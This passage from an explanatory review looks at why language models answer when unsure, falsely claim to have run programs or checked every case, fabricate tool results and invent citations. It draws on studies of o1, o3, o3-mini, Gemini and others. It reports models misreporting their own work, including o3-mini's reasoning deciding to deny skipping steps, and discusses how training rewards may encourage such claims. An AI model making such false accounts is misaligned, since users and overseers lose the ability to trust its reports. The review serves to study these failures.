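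A model can also recognise that it has no answer and still give one, as one did in the satisfiability tests of Hazra and colleagues. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) addresses a similar failure, in which a reasoning model detects that information is missing but doesn't abstain. The answer format in the satisfiability tests had no place for "I don't know", which probably contributed to the failure there. The training prompts in *Honesty over Accuracy* allow that answer. For logic puzzles, they tell the model to answer "I don't know" if the problem seems too complex or if it cannot reach a clear answer within 4,000 tokens.

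### Errors that are not guesses under uncertainty

The argument about grading applies to a model that is unsure and answers anyway. But *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that a wrong answer need not come from a random guess. A model can repeat a common misconception, or apply a rule of thumb where the rule fails, and assign the result a high probability.

The nine-person problem could produce this kind of error. Suppose a model relies on the Schönheim formula, and the formula gives the right value for nine out of ten similar-looking problems. If the model were 90% sure of each answer, it would be well calibrated on those problems. With a penalty of 3, its expected score would be 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 for answering "four" and 0 for abstaining, so the scoring rule would favour answering "four", even though that is wrong.

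## Do models claim calculations they never ran?

A model that wrongly answers "four" may also falsely claim that it ran a program or checked every case. Researchers have recorded such claims in ordinary chatbots, reasoning models and systems with working tools, but none of them asked about combinatorial designs. The rates depend so much on the wording of the request and the software around the model that no single figure applies to models in general.

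When a model claims to have run a program, a record of its tool calls can show whether it did. If it had no tool for running programs, the claim is false even when the answer is right. A claim to have checked every case by hand is harder to judge, because the model may have done so in a chain of thought that the user can't see.

### Running code without a code tool

In April 2025, Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, published the first detailed record of this behaviour in a reasoning model. It tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 that had no tool for running code, yet the model still reported the output of programs. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (O'Brien, Santos Alves et al., 2025) quotes Transluce's conclusion that o3 frequently invented actions and elaborately justified them when a user challenged it.

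In one conversation, o3 gave the value of a *modular power*, the remainder after dividing a large power of one number by another number, and said that it had "re-verified" the value in three ways. A model can work out a small modular power in writing. To find the remainder when 7^100 is divided by 13, for example, it can start with 7 and square repeatedly, keeping only the remainder each time. The powers 7², 7⁴, 7⁸, 7¹⁶, 7³² and 7⁶⁴ leave remainders of 10, 9, 3, 9, 3 and 9. Since 100 = 64 + 32 + 4, the answer is the remainder when 9 × 3 × 9 = 243 is divided by 13, which is 9. A model could do all this correctly and still falsely say that a program had confirmed it.

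Transluce's researchers noticed the behaviour in their own chats with o3. They then had another language model play the user in many more conversations, and an automated search of the transcripts for false claims found 71 claims of having used a laptop. Transluce warned against using its rates to compare models. Conversations designed to bring out a behaviour don't show how often ordinary users would see it, and questions that draw false claims from one model may not work as well on another.

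The same behaviour appears in ordinary conversations. O'Brien and colleagues studied WildChat, a public collection of chats with GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 from April 2023 to May 2024, on a service that offered no tools. The team screened 11,429 conversations that contained Python code and reviewed 754 of them by hand. In 84 of those reviewed, the user asked the model to run code or give its exact output, and in 85 the user treated the model as a calculator.

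The model said outright that it lacked an ability in 36% of the conversations about running code and 26% of those about calculations, compared with 63% of those requesting pictures and other non-text output. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that open refusals are rarer where the result is easier to fake. A text-only model can always produce a number but can't produce a picture. In some of the remaining conversations the model offered a script for the user to run, and in others it gave an answer without saying how it got it, so not all of them were fabrications.

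A user listed eleven numbers and asked a model which of them add up to 389. The model wrote a program to try the combinations, followed by an "Output" block with two solutions, 30 + 105 + 248 + 6 and 248 + 101 + 26 + 14. Both sums are correct, but 6 and 14 weren't on the user's list, so a correct program could not have printed either solution. It would also have finished almost instantly, because eleven numbers have only 2,047 combinations. The invented output met the condition that is easiest to see, the total, but used numbers that weren't allowed. A list of blocks for a combinatorial design can fail in a similar way, when every block has the right size but one pair is missing.

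### Claiming to have followed every step

A model without a code tool can still follow a program by hand. In an informal experiment, Halstead and Westover tested whether OpenAI's reasoning models would admit it when they hadn't done so. They gave each model a short factoring program and the number 6,340,427, and told it to carry out the program exactly as written and then say whether it had skipped any steps.

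The program tries 2, 3, 4 and so on as divisors, and stops when the square of the next divisor exceeds what is left of the number. Since 6,340,427 = 1861 × 3407, a full run has to try 1,860 divisors to find the first factor. At 20 tokens per divisor, that would take about 37,000 tokens. A model that does this correctly has to report both factors. If it says the number is prime, it must have skipped steps or made a mistake.

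Halstead and Westover ran five versions of the prompt about 30 times each on o1 and on o1-preview, an earlier version of the same model. In some versions, the code contained a hint that the number was prime. The table shows how many replies admitted to skipping steps and how many falsely claimed to have followed the program. The remaining runs either produced no clear claim or failed because the service had received too many requests.

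| Version of the prompt | o1-preview admitted | o1-preview false claim | o1 admitted | o1 false claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: strong hint | 19 | 3 | 0 | 9 |
| 2: strong hint, question reworded | 19 | 9 | 0 | 30 |
| 3: weaker hint | 11 | 12 | 1 | 26 |
| 4: no hint | 3 | 15 | 0 | 30 |
| 5: no hint, fixed answer format | 8 | 22 | 2 | 28 |
| All | 60 of 151 | 61 of 151 | 3 of 150 | 123 of 150 |

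By these counts, o1-preview made a false claim in 40% of its runs and o1 in 82%. The post's text gives 6.7% and 27%, which don't match its table. The counts also depend heavily on the prompt's wording. Between the first two versions of the prompt, which differ by only a few words, o1's false claims rose from 9 to 30.

It is unclear how hinting that the number is prime affects false claims of an exhaustive search. Halstead and Westover report that another model, o3-mini, made far fewer of these claims when they removed a comment implying that the number was prime, though it still called the number prime in almost every case. But in the table, removing the same comment (version 4 instead of version 3) raised the false claims from 12 to 15 for o1-preview and from 26 to 30 for o1.

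In one conversation, ChatGPT showed a summary of o3-mini's chain of thought. According to the summary, the model reached its answer by quick checks, noted that it had skipped steps, contrary to the instructions, and then decided to tell the user that it had skipped none. Halstead and Westover say they chose this example because the admission was so blatant. It therefore shows that this can happen, but not how often.

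### False results when tools are available

Access to tools doesn't prevent fabrication. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) tested 13 mostly older models on tasks such as looking up the weather or adding a calendar event. The tools were simulated, so a program could check every value against what the tool would have returned. GPT-4o never reported a tool's result when no tool had run in its 50 runs, but Gemini 2.0 Flash did so in 38.5% of its runs and Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B, an open model, in 42.5%, the highest rate. These rates are probably underestimates, because the automatic rule used to count such cases missed about a third of those that a language model acting as judge had flagged.

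Much of the problem came from the test software. A model was supposed to wait for a tool's result before answering, but the software also accepted a tool call and a final answer written together. When a model wrote both, the run ended before the tool started, so any result in the answer was the model's prediction. This happened in 462 of the 469 proprietary-model runs in which no tool ran, though not all of those 462 runs ended in a fabrication.

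After writing a tool call, a model can go on to write a likely result itself, as it would continue any other text, so the software has to interrupt it at the right point. Qwen2.5-14B made tool calls in 61% of runs with this software and in 93.5% when Gurram used the model's own format for calls. The rates therefore depend on the software as well as the model.

Simulated tools do not seem to be the main cause. In a small comparison, four OpenAI models attempted 80 tasks with simulated tools and again with real ones, including a Python interpreter and a calculator. They gave a confident answer without any successful tool call in 13.8% of the simulated runs and 11.6% of the real ones. This measure is broader than false claims of tool use, because it may include answers a model gave from memory without claiming to have used a tool.

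People can easily miss these fabrications. Three annotators judged 100 of Gurram's runs, seeing a description of each task but not the correct values. By majority vote, they accepted eight answers from models that had run no tool.

Users have made similar complaints about a newer model. *Why does Claude Code's Opus 4.8 fabricate tool results?* (2026), an independent web page, collects user reports about Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. In one report, the model invented output after the software cancelled part of a batch of tool calls. Such reports are a reason to investigate, but they don't show how often this happens.

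A tool can also run and return nothing useful. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) tested this by forcing Gemini 2.5 Flash to call a tool and then giving it an unusable result. A reply counted as dishonest if it presented a value that the result couldn't support, or if it declined for a made-up reason such as a privacy policy. On the 688 questions in the main analysis, 14.1% of replies were dishonest.

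The rate of dishonest replies depended mostly on whether the tool's result was marked as an error. None of the 172 replies was dishonest when it was, as with a timeout. When the result was marked "ok", 45.3% of replies were dishonest if the value had been replaced by "[REDACTED]", and 8.1% were if the result was empty. These rates include replies that repeated "[REDACTED]" or a garbled string as if it were the answer, so they overstate how often the model invented a new value.

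For a design problem, the way software reports a failure could change the model's answer. Suppose a solver runs out of time while looking for a covering with four groups. If the software returns a timeout error, the model will probably report that the search didn't finish. If the software returns an empty list marked "ok", the model may answer that no such covering exists, which the search did not prove.

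Sethi and colleagues reduced dishonest replies from 97 to 6 of the 688 by requiring the model to write a line before its answer stating whether the retrieval was "OK" or "FAILED". Telling the model to verify the result, without giving it a named way to report failure, reduced them only to 45. Every question in the test involved a failure, so the experiment doesn't show how often the extra line would make a model reject good data.

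### What training rewards

Halstead and Westover attribute their results to what the training process could observe. OpenAI trained o1 with *deliberative alignment*, in which the model first learns from examples of reasoning about written rules of conduct. In the reinforcement learning that follows, another model scores its replies without seeing the chain of thought.

A model that has used a shortcut when the user asked for a full procedure can start again, admit the shortcut, or claim to have followed the procedure. The scoring model can't distinguish a false claim from a true one, so it may score the false claim higher than the admission. Training would then make such claims more common, just as scoring only the final answer encourages guesses.

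Halstead and Westover point out that a false claim doesn't always improve a model's score. If the answer is wrong, the scoring model may give a confident reply a lower score than one that admits to a shortcut. A false claim therefore helps most when the shortcut is likely to have given the right answer. They use this to explain the hint's effect on o3-mini, since a hint that the number is prime would make "prime" seem more likely to be right. The counts for o1 and o1-preview don't support that part of the explanation.

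According to Halstead and Westover, OpenAI left the reinforcement learning stage of deliberative alignment out of o1-preview, which made about half as many false claims as o1. That stage may therefore contribute to false claims, though the two models may also differ in other training. It can't be the only cause, because o1-preview still made 61 false claims.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also invented program output in the WildChat conversations, before OpenAI had released any reasoning model. A related pressure from human ratings may have affected them. O'Brien and colleagues cite earlier work in which reinforcement learning from human feedback made replies more convincing without making them more correct. A person rating a reply can see that it contains program output, but may not know whether a program ran.

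Halstead and Westover also consider the more innocent explanation that a model might treat an order to test some 2,500 divisors by hand as an invitation to pretend, because the order is so strange. The model could think OpenAI's written rules allow this, since they give the instruction not to lie the same rank as a user's request, and later requests can sometimes override earlier instructions of that rank. If this confusion were the cause, larger models trained on the same rules should make fewer false claims, whereas more reinforcement learning should produce more of them if the cause were the rewards.

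A cleaner experiment would train two copies of the same model in the same way but show the scoring model only one copy's chain of thought. If the rewards explain the behaviour, the copy whose chain of thought was hidden should make more false claims.

### When the working is gone

Some chat systems delete the chain of thought after each reply. If the user then asks how the model got its answer, the model receives the earlier conversation but not its working, so it can't check whether it tried all 1,860 divisors or guessed after ten. If it wrote earlier that it had run a program, that sentence is its only record of the work, and the most natural continuation is an account consistent with it.

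This could explain why o3 defended its inventions so elaborately, but not why it made the false claim in the first place. It doesn't apply to the factoring test either, because the original prompt included the question about skipped steps, so the models could answer it while their working was still available.

Keeping the chain of thought would not guarantee a true account, as Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of its addition and the unreliable branch counts for satisfiability formulas suggest. To test fairly whether deleting the chain of thought causes false accounts, researchers could ask the same follow-up question in two copies of a conversation, one with the chain of thought kept and one with it deleted. If deletion is the cause, false accounts should be much rarer in the copy that keeps it.

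### Going along with the request

A user who writes "Run this code" assumes that the model can run code. A model that has learned to be agreeable may go along with this and supply what the user seems to expect. In one WildChat conversation, a user asked to see the contents of a log file. The model correctly replied that it had no access to log files and that the file path was only a placeholder. After the user repeated the request several times, the model wrote out the contents of an "example" file, a program to read it, and the program's supposed output. Its first answer was still in the conversation, so missing information can't explain the change.

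*Refusing the Impossible* (Dasu, Kundu and Tan, 2026) tested the effect of false assumptions by giving 17 open-weight models, which anyone can download, 270 programming requests that nobody could fulfil. Some asked for an algorithm that a theorem rules out, and others for a software package that doesn't exist. The models wrote code with no real basis in 54% of their replies and refused in 31%. In most of the other replies, they avoided the problem in a valid way, for example by correcting a misspelled name.

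The models accepted some false assumptions much more often than others. They accepted misspelled names of real packages on 14% of the prompts, but invented JavaScript packages with plausible names on 94%. If they had simply been agreeing with the user, they should have accepted both kinds often. The difference suggests that models often comply because nothing in the request looks wrong.

The wording of the request also matters. Requests phrased as routine work for internal documentation produced baseless code 64% of the time, compared with 44% for a casual question and 43% for a question from someone learning the language. In about a fifth of the bad replies, the model warned that the request might be impossible but wrote the code anyway. That figure is approximate because a human reviewer agreed with the automatic labels for this kind of behaviour only 67% of the time.

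Larger models were much better at recognising requests that were theoretically impossible. The failure rate on these requests fell from 84% for models with about 7 billion parameters or fewer to 32% for models with at least 80 billion. For requests involving invented packages and features, it fell only from 88% to 61%. By analogy, a large model might well refuse to write a program that solves a famously impossible problem, yet accept a request for the 15-point design with 21 blocks, because the arithmetic for that design works out and the request looks ordinary.

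A program that runs can also have a false description. In 43% of the bad replies that Dasu and colleagues found, the code would run and only the comments, names or explanation were wrong. A covering program could likewise try only a few thousand families and then print "minimum found".

To test whether false claims come from agreeing with the user or from lacking information about the setup, researchers could keep the task the same and vary what the user assumes. The user could say "run this program", ask whether the model can run it, or state that no interpreter is available. If false claims disappeared in the third version, missing information would be the likely cause. If they continued when the user insisted, agreement would be a better explanation.

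### Imitation or deception

People who discuss calculations online often run them on laptops, and a model that learned from their writing can say the same when it fills in how it reached an answer. Deception would be a strange purpose for the laptop claims, since hardly anyone would believe that a chatbot owns a laptop and the claim adds nothing to the answer. In another WildChat conversation, a user noticed that the model's total differed from the output of its own script, and the model replied that manual calculations are prone to "human error".

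Imitation alone is a less convincing explanation for claims that do support the answer. A user may well believe that a program confirmed a number, and a scoring model may reward a reply for seeming careful. Imitation and reward can both contribute, because training can reinforce a phrase that the model first produced by imitation.

A false claim is knowing deception only if the model has information that the claim is false and makes it anyway. The o3-mini conversation is the best evidence of such deception, since the summary of the model's reasoning described both the skipped steps and the decision to deny skipping them. But it is a single selected conversation, and the summary may not accurately reflect the reasoning. The o1 counts are much larger, but they don't show what the model's reasoning contained.

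In the experiments with failed tools, by contrast, Gemini 2.5 Flash seems mainly to have missed failures rather than concealed them. It reported every failure that the tool had clearly marked. If it were hiding failures to seem useful, it would have had as much reason to hide a timeout as a redacted value. These results are weak evidence about o1 and o3-mini, which were trained differently and faced a different task.

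Anthropic compared methods for making models more honest on cases where models state things they believe to be false. The best methods trained the model on general examples of avoiding deception or used prompts that encourage honesty. If the same training stopped a model from claiming calculations it never ran, that would suggest the model already had the information it needed to tell the truth.

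Honesty training might also just teach the model to deny running code. A good test would therefore mix conversations in which the model ran a program with similar ones in which it had no tool or the tool failed. The researchers would then ask the model what had run and compare each reply with the record of tool calls. A model that always denied running code would be wrong about the real runs. If the model answered correctly in all these cases after the training, but not before, that would be much stronger evidence that its earlier false claims were not simple mistakes.

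## How does a model come to cite a paper that does not exist?

A model that gives a covering number may also name a paper that supposedly proves it. It can do this without recalling any paper, because references follow a fixed form and the model can fill each part with words that are likely for the topic.

Soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, Hacker News user msravi wrote a forum post titled *ChatGPT produces made-up nonexistent references*. The user had asked ChatGPT for references on the mathematical properties of lists, and it gave five titles, each with a link.

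| Title | Named author |
|---|---|
| Introduction to the Mathematics of Lists | Peter J. Cameron |
| List Processing and Programming | John F. Sowa |
| List Processing in Prolog | David H. D. Warren |
| Introduction to the Mathematics of Lists and Trees | Meinard Müller |
| Mathematics of Lists and Trees | Markus N. Rabe |

According to msravi, none of these works exists and ChatGPT invented all five links. But some of the names belong to real people whose work suits the topic. Peter Cameron is a well-known combinatorialist who has written several textbooks, and David H. D. Warren helped develop Prolog, a programming language that uses lists heavily. When msravi looked up some of the names, their publication lists did not contain these titles.

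Three of the titles contain the phrase "Mathematics of Lists", each with a different author. The links also combine plausible parts. The one for Müller's supposed book includes the ISBN 978-3-319-05147-1, and the prefix 978-3-319 does belong to the publisher Springer. But the last digit of a 13-digit ISBN is determined by the other twelve. Multiplying those alternately by 1 and 3 and adding the results gives 9 + 21 + 8 + 9 + 3 + 3 + 9 + 0 + 5 + 3 + 4 + 21 = 95. The last digit must bring the total to a multiple of ten, so it should be 5, and the 1 in the link makes the ISBN invalid.

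### One likely part after another

A model writes a reference from left to right, and each part depends on the request and on what the model has already written. If the authors come first, the probability of the whole reference is

P(authors) × P(title | authors) × P(journal | authors, title) × P(year | authors, title, journal),

where the bar means "given" and every factor also depends on the request. If the model has memorised a paper, the authors and the first words of the title make the rest nearly certain. If it hasn't, each factor is spread over several likely values, and the software picks one of them. No factor measures whether a single paper has all of these details.

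Suppose a topic has 10 likely authors, 50 likely titles, 5 journals and 20 years. These combine into 50,000 reasonable-looking references. Even if 100 of them were real papers, a random combination would be false 99.8% of the time.

Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *GHOSTCITE*, similarly describe the process as combining real author names, plausible titles and prestigious venues. In one experiment, they gave models a representative paper for each area of computer science and asked for related references. In artificial intelligence, every reference from xAI's Grok-4-Fast was invalid, and a manual check found that the model had assembled most of them from the example in the prompt.

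The real researchers named in invented references also tend to be well known. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied the non-existent references that began to appear in scientific papers after ChatGPT's release. Names in these references were 22.2% less likely than usual to match a real researcher's profile, so models often invent the names too. But the researchers who did match had 68.8% more publications than the authors in comparable real references. We would expect this if models pick names that occur often in writing on the topic, as Peter Cameron's does in combinatorics.

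A model that has memorized a paper should give the same title again when someone repeats the request, whereas random combinations should vary. Xu and colleagues measured this with a stability score, which is 1 minus the number of different titles divided by the total number of references. GPT-5 averaged 0.51 for valid references and 0.04 for invalid ones. At those scores, 100 valid references would contain 49 different titles, and 100 invalid ones would contain 96.

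Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, found the same pattern by running each prompt three times. Of the titles that came up once, 28.6% matched a real paper, compared with 88.9% of those that came up two or three times.

The real papers that models cite tend to be famous. In Naser's test, their median citation count was at least several hundred for every model, while a typical paper in those fields had between 50 and 100 citations. This loosely fits the theorem about facts that occur only once in the training data. Papers about a single covering number are rarely famous, so a model may have learned that such papers exist without learning their details.

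### How a familiar name can prevent "I don't know"

A model can decline to name a paper, and many have learned to do so. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers published evidence of how this can fail. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, and it answered "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton. When asked about Josh Batson, a researcher with a less familiar name, the model declined to name a paper.

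The researchers traced this behaviour to *features*, patterns of activity inside the model that correspond to recognisable concepts. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features that lead to "I can't answer" are active by default when a user asks a question, but other features that respond to familiar names suppress those features. The researchers suggest that Karpathy's name was familiar enough to suppress the refusal, even though the model couldn't recall any of his papers. The model then gave a likely title from his field.

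The researchers also tested the mechanism directly with a made-up person called Michael Batkin. Normally, the model said it didn't know which sport he played. When they activated the features for a known answer, it said he played chess.

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, reported a similar mechanism in other models. They found internal directions that indicate whether a model recognises something such as a film or an athlete. Strengthening the "known" direction made a chat model invent facts about unfamiliar names, and strengthening the "unknown" direction made it refuse to answer questions about familiar ones.

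These experiments help explain why a model answers instead of refusing, but not how it puts together a whole reference. The Karpathy answer is also a single example, and the paper it named was real. The name "Peter Cameron" or the term "covering designs" might suppress a refusal in the same way, but neither experiment tested this.

### How often the references are false

Xu and colleagues tested 13 models from 2024 and 2025 on 40 areas of computer science. In each prompt, they required exactly 10, 20 or 30 "realistic and credible" references and forbade an empty list, explanations and apologies. A model that followed these instructions couldn't indicate that it had run out of papers it could recall.

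A program then searched scholarly databases and the web for each title. It counted a reference as invalid if the closest title it found was no more than 90% similar, letter by letter. It did not check the authors, journal or year. In a manual check of 400 references marked invalid, 392 were invalid.

By this measure, half of the 331,809 references were invalid. The rate ranged from 14.23% for DeepSeek V3.1 to 94.93% for Tencent's Hunyuan-A13B.

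Naser asked ten models for papers on about 100 topics in structural engineering, climate science, biomedicine and AI. The prompt told them to cite only papers they were confident existed, but also to list at least eight. The share of citations that were fabricated ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

Naser's program gave each reference up to 100 points for its best match in three databases, with 60 for the title, 20 for the authors and 20 for the year, and counted anything below 80 as a hallucination. If a model cited Rosin's paper *Using Code Generation to Solve Open Instances of Combinatorial Design Problems* with the right author and year but stopped the title after "Open Instances", it would have 7 of the 11 title words and earn 38 points for the title and 78 in all. The program would count the reference as a hallucination even though a reader could easily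 find the paper.

Such cases make a large difference to the measured rates. Another model with web search checked 75 of the references that scored between 65 and 79, and judged 71 to be real. When Naser lowered the threshold to 65, the highest rate among the ten models fell from 56.8% to 23.8%. The table compares these results with those of Xu and colleagues for some of the models.

| Model | Xu and colleagues | Naser, threshold 80 | Naser, threshold 65 |
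|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 14.2% | 28.9% | 14.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 45.8% | 33.5% | 11.8% |
| GPT-5 | 50.9% | not tested | not tested |
| GPT-5-mini | not tested | 11.4% | 9.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 21.8% | not tested | not tested |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | not tested | 56.8% | 22.8% |

The two models with the lowest rates at the threshold of 80, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano, also gave the fewest references. Given the same prompts, GPT-5-mini gave 3,555 references and Claude Haiku 4.5 gave 6,834, but GPT-5-mini named more confirmed papers (3,149 compared with 2,949). Naser suggests that the GPT-5 models may cite only when they are confident. That would be a form of abstention, but the experiment didn't measure confidence.

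Newer models weren't always better. The rate fell from 45.3% for GPT-4o-mini to 11.4% for GPT-5-mini, but rose from 48.8% for Claude Haiku 3.5 to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Both changes are smaller at the lower threshold, but their directions stay the same.

Naser also ran a control test that instructed models not to cite any papers, and none of the 3,030 replies contained a reference. Naser concludes that models invent references only when someone asks for them, but the test doesn't show what models would do if the prompt didn't mention references.

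### Why an average would mean little

The studies measured different things, so averaging their rates would not be sensible. DeepSeek V3.1 and Llama 4 Maverick, which appear in both, are 32 percentage points apart in the results of Xu and colleagues but less than 5 points apart in Naser's, where Llama comes out ahead at the lower threshold. The prompts, fields and matching rules all differed, so we can't tell from the results which of these caused the change.

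How often a model gives false references depends heavily on the prompt. In Naser's test, 74.1% of references were false when the prompt asked for recent work and 55.0% when it asked for the most important papers. The overall rate was 41.7%, lower than either, so it must include other prompts, apparently those that gave the model a list of real papers to choose from. Including these prompts makes the headline rates understate how often models get references wrong from memory, although the strict matching rule has the opposite effect.

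Recent papers are harder to cite correctly because fewer of them appear in the training data. Xu and colleagues found that 27.61% of the references dated 2000 were invalid, compared with 98.75% of those dated 2025. Without a working search tool, a model can't know about papers that appeared after its training data ends, so any reference to one is a guess.

Xu and colleagues found no consistent benefit from turning on search and step-by-step reasoning, and GPT-5's rate rose from 42.5% to 59.0%. But they used an outside service whose settings may not have activated the developers' full search tools.

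*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) studied the web links in answers from ten models and research systems, most of which could search. Between 3% and 13% of the links were dead and had no copy in the Internet Archive, so the pages probably never existed. For four of OpenAI's models, none of the dead links, about 110 in all, had an archived copy. Rao and colleagues think these models may have generated the addresses rather than copied them from search results. But a link is only part of a reference, and a working link can still lead to an irrelevant page.

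The newer rates in the table are mostly for models that their developers have since replaced, and the best-known early figures are no better a guide to current models. *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) repeats those early figures from a 2023 study by Walters and Wilder, in which 55% of GPT-3.5's references and 18% of GPT-4's were entirely invented.

### Invented papers and real papers with wrong details

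A false reference may describe a paper that nobody wrote, or a real paper with the wrong title, authors or year. In the second case, a reader can often still find the paper.

Naser's scores suggest that partial recall is common. Among the references below the threshold of 80, 58.3% scored between 65 and 79 and were probably real papers. Another 31% scored between 50 and 64, and Naser describes them as corrupted versions of real titles. Only 6.0% scored below 30, meaning they resembled no paper in the databases. But the score is not a reliable test of whether a reference is invented. A title that shares no words with any real paper still scores 40 if the authors and year are right. A real title with the wrong authors and year scores 60, so it counts as a hallucination even at the lower threshold.

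Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, tested this more directly. They gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, all with web search, the title and at least the first author of 931 real papers and asked for complete references. The models got 83.6% of the individual details right, but only 50.9% of the references were entirely correct. Accuracy was 27.7 percentage points lower for recent papers than for highly cited ones, so the models evidently still relied on memory.

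These figures also suggest that errors tend to occur in the same references. Rao and Callison-Burch scored about 23,000 details in 2,793 references, roughly eight per reference. If each detail had an independent 83.6% chance of being correct, about 24% of the references (0.836⁸) would be entirely correct, but the actual share was twice that.

Rao and Callison-Burch found two patterns in the errors. In some references, the authors, title and venue were all wrong, as if the model had substituted another paper. In others, only one detail was wrong, such as a number. The parts of a reference are therefore not independent. The model often recalls or retrieves a whole record, and it is most likely to invent one when it has only fragments.

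A false reference does not prove that an author used a language model, because people make similar mistakes without one. Xu and colleagues found 16 papers that cite a 2020 paper on image recognition under the same wrong title, and traced the error to the "cite" button on OpenReview, a website for reviewing papers. They also found a reference to a non-existent conference paper in a publication from the summer of 2022, before ChatGPT's release.

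### References in mathematics

No study here measured references about combinatorial designs. The closest figure comes from Xu and colleagues, whose 40 areas included discrete mathematics as a branch of computer science. In discrete mathematics, 49.3% of references were invalid, close to the overall average of 50.3%. The rate was 32.2% in computational complexity, which studies how hard problems are to compute, and 80.2% in digital libraries. Mathematical topics therefore don't seem to have unusually high or low rates of invalid references.

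Results for mathematics were better when Rao and colleagues tested web links, though they checked only whether the pages loaded. In Claude Sonnet 4.5's answers about mathematics, 4.0% of the links were dead, the model's lowest rate in any field, compared with 17.4% in medicine.

A mathematical reference usually points to a particular theorem, and none of these checks would reveal that a real paper, cited with all the right details, doesn't contain that theorem. *QED* (2026), which describes a system for writing proofs, reports that models invent theorem numbers, attribute results to the wrong sources and cite statements that the source doesn't contain. When the system had no separate step for checking references, a "high percentage" of the references in research-level proofs by Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 had such errors. The paper's account gives no exact rate, but both models are newer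 than any that Xu and colleagues tested.

For example, a model could support the answer "four" for C(9,5,2) by citing the real 1995 paper by Gordon, Kuperberg and Patashnik for a theorem the paper doesn't contain. Searching for the title would confirm that the paper exists, but the model's proof would still depend on a false theorem, because the true value is five.

### The spread into published papers

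Some invented references appear in published papers. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, examined all 17,842 papers from three major computational linguistics conferences and their workshops in 2024 and 2025. They found at least one false reference in 20 papers from 2024 (0.28%) and 275 from 2025 (2.59%). At the last conference in the study, the share was 3.7%.

To find them, a program extracted about 740,000 references, selected those that mentioned a computational linguistics venue or the preprint server arXiv, and flagged titles with no close match in the databases. The researchers then checked 2,950 papers by hand. They counted a reference as false if they could find no such paper, or if a similar paper existed but at least two important details in the reference were wrong. The 2.59% therefore reflects some inaccurate references to real papers, but it misses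 invented papers from other fields because the program didn't select them.

The program flagged 1,035 papers in 2024 and 1,915 in 2025, and the share of flagged papers that really had a false reference rose from about 2% to 14%. More flagging alone therefore can't explain the increase in papers with false references. Sakai and colleagues caution that authors may have copied some of these references from other sources rather than directly from a model.

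Xu and colleagues did a similar audit of 56,381 papers from AI and computer security conferences. After checking the flagged references by hand, they found 603 that they couldn't trace and 136 that were real papers with wrong details. Between 2020 and 2024, an average of 0.89% of papers had at least one of these errors, and in 2025 the figure was 1.61%. The program compared only titles, so it would have missed a real title with the wrong authors, and the true number of references with wrong details must be higher.

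The increase has continued at one computing education conference, whose proceedings contained 3 verified invented references in 2025 and 17 in 2026, according to *Testing Our Foundations* (2026).

Zhao and colleagues examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. They searched for each title in large databases and then in Google Scholar. Some real references fail such a search because of spelling errors or missing records, but the share that failed was fairly stable until late 2022. They treated this share as the normal error rate and counted any later excess as hallucinations. The method estimates how many references are invented but doesn't identify which ones. The table gives the excess in August 2025, the last month of data.

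| Collection | Main subjects | Estimated share of references invented |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | Mathematics, physics, computer science | 0.39% |
| bioRxiv | Biology | 0.21% |
| SSRN | Social sciences, law, humanities | 1.91% |
| PubMed Central | Biomedicine, in journals | 0.27% |

These figures are shares of references, so they are not comparable with the shares of papers in the conference audits. A paper has dozens of references, and it counts in the audits if even one is false.

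Zhao and colleagues estimate that the four collections gained 146,932 invented references in 2025. They call the estimate conservative, but they assumed that the trend up to August continued for the rest of the year. They also warn that their matching may be less reliable for heavily mathematical papers.

The evidence that language models caused most of the increase is good but indirect. The excess began after ChatGPT's release and grew fastest from the middle of 2024. It was higher in fields where the wording of abstracts suggested more use of language models, and in individual papers with such wording. Most affected papers contained only a few invented references among many real ones. Authors may have accepted a model's mostly correct list without looking up every entry.

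Reviewers don't reliably catch these references. In a small survey by Xu and colleagues, 23 of 30 reviewers said they didn't check references thoroughly. Zhao and colleagues examined the published versions of 2,241 biology preprints that had contained unmatched references, and estimated that 85.3% of the invented references were still there.

An invented reference can then start to look real. Google Scholar creates entries for works that it finds only in other papers' reference lists, and Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of entries that match no real publication. Later authors may copy these references, and later models may learn them from the published papers. Zhao and colleagues' search accepted a title if Google Scholar listed several papers citing it, so their count misses invented references that spread widely enough.

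## What is behind a model's claim to have reviewed the literature?

Models often make claims about how they found their references. For example, after giving a covering number, a model may write that it reviewed the literature and found nothing better. It may have done so, or it may have read nothing. The table lists four possibilities and what a user with access to the tool call record could see of each.

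| What happened | What the user can see |
|---|---|
| The model had no search tool and read nothing | No searches in the record, though the reply may still contain a summary and references |
| The model ran a search but opened none of the results | A search in the record, but no opened pages |
| The model opened sources that don't support its claim | Opened pages and working links, but the passages don't match the claim |
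| The model opened sources and summarised them fairly | Opened pages and working links, and the passages match the claim |

A user who sees only the final reply may not be able to tell these four cases apart, because the wording can be identical in all of them.

### Claims to have read a linked page

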